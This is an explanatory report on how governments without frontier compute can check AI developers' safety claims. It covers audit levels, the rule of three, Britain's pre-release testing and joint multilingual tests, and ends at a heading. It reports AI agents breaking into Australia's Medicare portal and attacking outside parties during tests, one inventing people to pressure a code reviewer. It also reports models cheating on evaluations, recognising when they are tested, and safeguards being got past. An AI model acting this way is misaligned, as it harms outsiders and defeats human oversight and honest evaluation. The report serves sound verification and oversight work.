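# How a state without frontier compute can check an AI developer's safety claims

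## What it means to check a safety claim without repeating the work

Developers of advanced AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. A developer may claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, or that its staff ran a certain test before release and the model passed. Governments rely on such safety claims when they decide whether to buy a model, how to regulate it, and whether to allow its use in hospitals. The most capable models come from a few companies in the United States and China, and hardly any other state has frontier compute, the chips and power needed to train such models. A government elsewhere that wants to act as verifier, the party that checks a claim, has to do so without redoing the developer's work.

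In 2026 Australia found out how dependent a government can be on an AI developer. In June an AI agent (a model that acts by itself, such as by browsing the web and running code) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York that September, OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The agent was blocked repeatedly but found a way round, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

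The government learned of the breach in September, because OpenAI told it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach happened in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The government then added a much shorter delay of its own. Agency staff noticed the email the following afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived.

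Once it had the email, Services Australia could check some of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and the agency's security staff confirmed the flaw on their own machines. OpenAI also wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. The Australian Signals Directorate, the state's cyber intelligence agency, could help look for traces of such access on the servers. But checking how OpenAI had searched its billions of runs, and what else it had found, would have required OpenAI's own logs. Testing ChatGPT would not have revealed the episode either, because the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.

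### Five kinds of safety claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. Many of developers' promises don't meet that definition. For example, it is hard to see what would refute one of the paper's sample claims, "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". Claims precise enough to check come in five kinds, which need quite different evidence.

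1. An identity claim is about which model is running. A developer might tell a regulator that the model now serving customers is the one that government testers examined in the spring.
2. A capability claim is that a model can do something, such as break into a simulated company network. One success under fair conditions settles it.
3. An absence claim is that a model lacks an ability or a tendency: it cannot guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, say, or it has no hidden objective. No single observation settles that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give sample wording for an auditor who has had three weeks with a model and "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That is some way short of "cannot".
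4. A conduct claim is about what the developer did: that it ran a test the way it described, monitored its agents, or left certain data out of training.
5. An effect claim is about what happens to people who use the model, for example that beginners with its help do no better at laboratory work than beginners with a search engine. The evidence comes from human trials, in which researchers assign volunteers to the two groups at random and compare the results.

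A state could repeat a human trial without frontier compute. It would need volunteers, a laboratory and some months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by the time the trial produces results.

Most sentences in a developer's safety report combine several kinds of claim. The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues separates them using a method from nuclear and aviation safety called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence. The analyst splits a top-level claim into subclaims, writes down the argument that connects each piece of evidence to its subclaim, and marks anything unsupported as an assumption. For example, the claim "this model cannot help with a serious cyberattack" holds only if the test tasks cover the attacks people would really try, the testers elicited the model's best performance, the released version is the tested version, and the developer reported all the results. A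 state that cannot check whether the developer reported all the results can still check the other conditions, but it should record that its conclusion depends on the developer's honesty about its results.

### Two meanings of "cannot rerun"

A state may be unable to repeat a model's training, or unable to repeat a test on an existing model. These problems are easy to confuse but have different remedies.

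Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, but spending on AI infrastructure indicates the scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle above $700 billion for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large computing centres, which would total about €30 billion if private investors supply the two thirds that Brussels hopes for. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 backers, plans a cluster of roughly 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. A state that caught up would also have to keep adding computing power to stay level. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, estimates that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six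 months for a decade, which amounts to roughly a millionfold increase.

Repeating the run would also be a limited check. Training involves chance, so the same recipe produces a closely similar model but probably not an exact copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that many properties of these models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, because the methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough. A second training run could support a conduct claim about how much computing the first one took, but it would provide very little evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

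Repeating a test usually takes little compute because the model has already been trained. Running it on a set of questions, or even on a simulated network in a government cyber test, takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training. The state needs permission to use the model, people who know how to get the best performance out of it, and a secure place to work.

The developer grants permission, but the developer's home state can legally revoke that permission. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

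The secure workplace matters because both sides have secrets. The developer has its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and a government may have test questions about pathogens. One way to protect both is a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial of an enclave by Britain's institute and Anthropic. The trial took under two hours to run, but it used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public.

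States without frontier compute differ widely in how much of this checking they can do. Britain can do more than most. Its AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and it can examine some American models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit testing by the British institute and its American counterpart with finding problems that developers then fixed. Singapore, Canada and Australia also have institutes. They can design a test and run it once someone gives them a model, but they have less influence over developers than Britain has and gain more from sharing the work with other governments. Kenya belongs to the international network of these institutes but has no testing body on that scale. It can test public products, but for most other claims it has to depend on reliance, which means accepting another authority's findings in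 place of its own examination. Skilled staff and bargaining power explain more of the difference between these countries than chips do, since none of them could repeat a frontier training run.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts an outside tester's access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights and everything computed from them, and can retrain the model a little to see what changes.

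Each added level of access makes a tester less likely to miss a danger. A public model refuses many requests, which can hide what it is able to do, so even black-box testers want a version with the refusals removed and the safety filters off. A tester who can see word probabilities can read that the model gave a dangerous answer a 2% chance, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times and counting. With white-box access, testers can also use the model's internal activity to search for weaknesses, and they find failures that they would not find by asking questions alone.

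The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" access don't have settled definitions. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as something a black-box tester may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under grey-box access in its glossary, but alongside black-box access in the description of its lowest audit level. A government negotiating with a developer would do better to name the signals it wants than to ask for "black-box" or "grey-box" access.

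Testers also need information and time, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately from access to the model. The information includes details of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own results. The time testers get before release ranges from none to more than twenty working days. Britain's institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For some claims, deeper access to the model doesn't help. For example, a state with all the weights of the agent that entered the Medicare portal could not tell from them whether anyone at OpenAI was watching it that night.

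Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, criminals could use a leaked version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and supporting testers takes staff time. The usual compromise is structured access, in which testers work with the model on agreed terms, through an interface that can return some internal measurements, but never receive a copy.

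### Five ways to check

The most direct check is to repeat the test, or run a better one, on the same model. This works very well for capability claims. But the state must trust that the model behind the interface is the one the claim is about, unless it can check that separately.

When a developer has run thousands of tests, a verifier can repeat a sample of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, and at the second, auditors redo some of the developer's internal tests to see whether it ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it cannot catch what the developer did not disclose. They use the term "completeness problem" for the task of making sure that a developer has disclosed every relevant system and training run. Australia faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when it did not know that there was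 an incident to ask about.

Inspecting records means reading logs, minutes and accounts of computing use, and interviewing staff. A state has few other ways to check most claims about a developer's conduct. But the developer wrote the records, and may have falsified them. Reports from employees who know what the logs omit are one of the few ways to expose a carefully kept false record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software and hardware.

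A technical proof lets a verifier rely partly on mathematics or engineering instead of trust. For example, a chip can sign a statement about which software it is running, and a distant party can check the signature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks verifiers can already, or soon could, establish how much computing a developer uses, roughly where, and whether it followed declared test procedures. The expert estimates the board collected for hardware good enough to work between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even a perfect proof covers only the computation. It can show that a test ran on a given model and produced a given score, but not that the test was a good one.

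The last way is to rely on someone else's check. Any state can do this with few resources, but it then depends on all the assumptions behind that check, including any that nobody wrote down.

### Whom a check convinces

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. Assurance is the justified confidence that results. It differs from truth because good evidence can support a false claim, and a developer's claim may be true even if no outsider has grounds to believe it. Credibility is a separate question of whether people who took no part in the check have reason to share the confidence of those who did.

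A British official who has watched a model fail at a secret set of weapons questions may be quite sure of what happened, while an official in Nairobi gets only a one-paragraph summary. Britain cannot share the questions without spoiling them for the next test, and it may have promised the developer not to publish the details. The same test can therefore give Britain assurance but carry little credibility elsewhere, especially with a government that suspects Britain of going easy on an ally's companies. This matters a great deal for an international agreement, but hardly at all for a British ministry deciding whether to buy the model.

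*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and would miss any deliberate concealment. Auditors at the second level would catch negligence but still miss sophisticated fraud or a hidden training run. At the third, auditors see everything and stay for years, but Brundage and colleagues concede that even then a very sceptical outsider would not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. Only the top level, which they call "treaty-grade", is meant to work even if the company takes every chance to deceive. It requires inspections at short notice and several independently chosen audit teams that share no tools or dependencies. Much of that extra effort seems to go towards convincing outsiders who would not take one team's word. The two upper levels were not yet feasible when the paper came out in January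 2026. Brundage and colleagues guessed that, with prompt investment, they might become feasible in early and late 2027 respectively.

### What a clean test record can show

Governments often care most about absence claims, and the usual evidence for them is a long series of tests without a failure. Basic probability theory puts an upper limit on what such a series can show.

Suppose that a model fails, in whatever way the tester is worried about, on a fraction *p* of tasks. It gets through one randomly chosen task without failing with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is the chance that the tester sees a spotless record although the fault is there. To find an upper bound, the tester asks how large *p* could be before a spotless record became implausible, and by convention draws the line at a probability of 5%:

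(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than one in twenty. A tester cannot distinguish a true rate of zero from one in five thousand with these results. For a product that handles a million tasks a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean a thousand failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure, which would be hard for a team with less than a week. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are really 100 questions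 in thirty wordings each, the bound may be closer to 3%.

The same calculation applies to samples of records. If a developer has falsified one log entry in a hundred and an inspector checks 300, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This holds only if the inspector picks the entries at random from a complete log. If the developer chooses which 300 to show, it can leave out all the false ones.

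For an AI model, two further assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. One is that the tests resemble real use. People who want to misuse a model search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and they can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, they have an even chance of success after about 700 independent attempts and a 95% chance after 3,000. Ordinary use can also fall outside the tests. OpenAI's agent was doing routine research on medical spending when it broke into the Medicare portal, and a test set of hacking requests would not have included that task.

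The other assumption is that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Some models can detect that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves more safely in tests could produce 3,000 clean results and still behave unsafely with real users. Increasing *n* with the same kind of test does not reduce this error. To find it, a verifier would need access to the model's internal signals or records of what it does with real users, and a state with black-box access has neither.

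## Britain's early testing of American models, and the 17 days without it

Britain tests American AI models before release because their developers let it. It set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to find out what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need legislation to get it.

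AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year the two institutes had together tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release.

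Money does not seem to be the institute's main constraint. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government.

### What the developers hand over

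The institute can use versions of a model that the public never gets. Developers usually add classifiers to a model, which are filters that block dangerous requests or behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can turn these filters off as a "trusted testing partner".

The institute doesn't get long to test a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. In that time it put the model through its hardest hacking test twelve times, and the median run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length would have taken more than a week one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. A tester can do that only if the whole test is ready before the model arrives.

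The institute publishes the names of the models it tests, their success rates and comparisons between rival companies. It published its GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. Some of its findings are unfavourable to developers. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But readers can't tell whether the institute agreed to leave anything out, so another government relying on its findings has to allow for possible omissions.

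### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI's account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model had completed any of them.

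Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves a sequence of dozens of steps. So the institute had also built a cyber range, a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

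Three successes in ten attempts are more than enough to show that the model *can* take over this network, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was 30%, a tester with time for only three runs would have seen three failures about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and might have reported that the model could not take over the network.

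The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would make any progress against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test did not show what it could do with the industrial part.

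### The hardest range, December 2026

To address the missing defences, the institute built a harder range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

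GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range in all twelve runs, without human help. The median run cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

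Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that the model can reliably succeed on this network. By the same reasoning as for a clean test record, its true success rate there is above about 78%, with 95% confidence, since 0.78^12 is roughly 0.05. Twelve failures would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because a model that fails twelve times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 22%, which is more than enough for an attacker who can try again.

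The network was still easier than a real one in some ways. No security team was watching it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than intended. The model's safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The institute has so far reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models.

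The test could check a statement by OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the company's own term for a level of danger. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. The twelve break-ins would have been hard to reconcile with a lower rating.

### Cheap to run, slow to build

Almost any government could afford such runs. If the median cost is close to the average, all twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs together cost about $2,000. Runs on the older range were cheaper. According to The Decoder, AISI put a full run of The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

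Models do better when testers let them work for longer, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who stops early to save money may therefore underestimate what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

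Building the test is the harder part. In November 2024, a year after it was founded, AISI wrote that its test sets had taken thousands of staff hours. Zero Energy took five months to build, with help from a specialist firm and a national cyber agency, and two models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it. The range can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but it can't distinguish between models that solve it every time. A government that wants to keep testing at the frontier therefore has to keep building new ranges and keep the details of each one secret until it has used it.

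Smaller states can reuse some of this work. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it. Smaller states can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. So a state with no access to American models before release can learn roughly what they could do half a year ago. That is a long delay for a power company that has to secure its network this winter.

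What a state can't build or borrow is permission to test the newest closed models with their safeguards off.

### When the test itself went wrong

Turning off a model's safeguards also makes the tester responsible for what the model does. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a cyber test had used their internet connection to act against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute published an account in August.

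The test compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

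Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about 21%, against one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often either model goes wrong in general. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents also found and used public messages and accounts that this agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

The institute blamed its own choices for part of this. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But the prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. General network security raised the alert three days after the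 first of the actions, and the team then stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them. It would restrict internet access, monitor evaluations while they ran, and redesign them on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. By 1 October it had made the changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned an independent review by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

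The day after the institute's alert, the security company Irregular had a similar accident, which OpenAI describes in the same account. Irregular had meant to keep its test off the internet, but a configuration error gave OpenAI's models access, and they broke into a real website. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI then said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it handles testers' requests for internet access. That is a reasonable precaution, but it also gives OpenAI more say over how its models are tested.

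### How Washington took control of access

The US government had already intervened by then, with an export-control order in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company withdrew both models, Mythos and Fable, which were its most advanced (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

Later that month the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, one of them the Office of the National Cyber Director. OpenAI agreed, and it had good reason to, since it had just seen a competitor lose its best products to an export order. By mid-July,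 Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described power over access as shifting from the companies to the government.

Neither step singled out Britain. But in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. The announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

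Two days later Politico reported that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on unnamed sources, but a British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg the next day, so the request itself is fairly well established. The White House didn't reply to either outlet.

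The stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior administration official gave Politico a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. On that account Washington was asking only to test first, which could still leave the British no time to test before release if the American agencies finished just before launch.

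Anthropic appears to have complied. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic twice within a month did not submit a model to the institute. The reports establish that OpenAI received the request but not how it responded, because the company declined to comment. The institute could still do some work on American models, and on 28 September it published its simulation results for GPT-6 Astra.

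On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give the institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for at least one developer, Anthropic, which had held back Mythos 5.1 before anyone reported the request. For about the first week of the 17 days, the institute had not yet resumed its riskiest cyber tests anyway.

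The reason for the US reversal is unclear. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of the Telegraph story, interprets it as part of a softer attitude to international safety work. Two days before the reversal, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The timing makes that interpretation plausible, but neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The reversal did have an effect, because within a month the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

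### Does goodwill cost the institute its independence?

Critics of voluntary access can point out that an institute that needs a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the last one. It might soften a sentence or delay a result until after the launch, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. The company also decides what to submit, so a model it keeps for its own use may never reach the institute. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model of this sort.

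The institute's policy is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after news of the reversal, says that the institute wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The institute might have taken a different position if it had powers over developers, but without them it could hardly have said anything else.

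The counterargument is that goodwill has given Britain a great deal of access. The institute gets models before release with their filters off, and it has tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems, which goes well beyond running a model on a set of questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access only since August 2026, so its record is much shorter. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to write one that makes the company's engineers helpful when a test breaks down partway through.

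The institute's publications are also evidence against the suspicion that it protects the companies. Its August report named Mythos 5 as the source of nearly all the misconduct in the institute's own test. Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model within weeks, but the reporting attributes that decision to the White House, which suggests it was not a punishment for the report. On the public evidence, Britain's dependence has affected which models the institute sees, and when, more than what it writes about them. This is only weak reassurance, because softened wording would be much harder to detect than delayed or denied access.

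A legal power to require early testing would not have prevented the September dispute. Britain could make such testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so Anthropic would have had no British sales to lose. And if a British law required Anthropic to share a model while an American order forbade it, the company would most likely obey the American government, which can shut it down. Early access requires the consent of both the developer and its home state, and Parliament can influence only the developer's.

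Cavanaugh and Camilleri have little hope that compulsion would work. They propose that the institute reduce its dependence on early access by helping to build a British AI auditing industry and doing more research on subjects such as verification. This would make the institute more useful when it can't get early access, but it wouldn't replace that access, because British auditors would need access to the models too.

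### Which claims this access can check

Early access with the safeguards off is best suited to checking claims about what a model can do. The institute doesn't have to take a developer's word that a model can break into a hardened network, because it has watched the model do so. It still has to trust that the developer handed over the strongest version of the model. If OpenAI had supplied a weaker one, the test would probably have understated the danger, and the institute could not have told from the results.

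The institute's tests can disprove a claim that a model can't do something or that its safeguards can't be bypassed, but they can't confirm one. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that gets past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems, which disproves any claim that such safeguards always hold. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy within the attempts and budget it had, but it may still be able to break into such a network. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In April 2026 an agent in one of the institute's sealed test environments worked out which organisation was running it.

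Access before release does little to show that the released model is the one that was tested. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra until 13 November, and OpenAI launched it some days later. The company could have trained the model further or changed its filters in that time. A tester who compared the two versions on harmless questions would notice a large difference but could easily miss a small change in a dangerous skill. Britain has to take OpenAI's word that the versions are similar enough for the test results to apply to the released model.

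Checking claims about how a model affects people depends more on having human participants than on early access. The institute has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025, and a government without its connections could do the same with a publicly available model.

The institute has started checking conduct claims by testing companies' internal monitors. Such a test can show that a monitor misses certain kinds of misbehaviour. To check whether the company had the monitor running on a particular night in June, and whether anyone read its alerts, Britain would need the company's logs, which it has no right to demand.

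## Joint model tests by ten governments

Most governments have neither Britain's testing staff nor its access to developers, so some have begun to share the work of testing models. Ten have done so since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members now describe their purpose as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

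The network has no inspectors of its own and no right to see anyone's model. One or more of the national institutes run each test, on whatever model they can get. Shortly before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of separate bodies without formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. Britain is its coordinator for 2026.

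The members have published three joint exercises. They wanted to learn how to test together, and they warned readers not to treat the results as judgments of whether a model was safe to release. So none of the exercises checked a developer's safety claim, but they did measure how far competent testers' results can differ on the same model, which every verifier needs to know.

### November 2024: three teams and one model

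The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The pilot used three public sets of questions: school mathematics problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a test in fourteen languages, which only the American team ran (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

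On the mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three had first shown the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. To find out why their scores differed, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and had extracted its final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

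Singapore's test therefore caused the six-point shortfall. A state working alone might have compared its 90% with a developer's published 96% and accused the developer of inflating the score. To rule out its own error, it would have needed the developer's code and transcripts as well as the model.

The reading test produced a wider spread, with scores of 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. This time the scores differed because of the teams' instructions to the model, not because of a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. For a claim that a model lacks a capability, the highest score matters most, because people who want to misuse the model will also work on their instructions. A government with only the British result would have underestimated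 the model by more than nine points.

In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given it worked examples in English even for questions in other languages, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers in future tests.

### February 2025: ten languages

For the second exercise, the members translated test prompts from English into nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and the translators produced more than 6,000 new ones. Singapore ran them all on two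 open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems. Another AI model graded the answers, and then native speakers at the institutes graded them again.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The members did not publish which model was which. Overall, every language came within about 10 to 15% of English, but on jailbreaks at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories. A developer that has tested its safeguards only in English therefore has weak grounds for claiming that they work in languages such as Kiswahili.

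The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one prompt, for example, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

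Human grading also caused problems. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016. A prompt meant to get the model to infringe that copyright therefore could not test whether it would.

Britain led a separate cyber strand, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises. Its staff gave Mistral Large 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, and ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French test set ten times each. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on instructions and software beforehand, so they spent less time working out why results differed.

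### July 2025: agents

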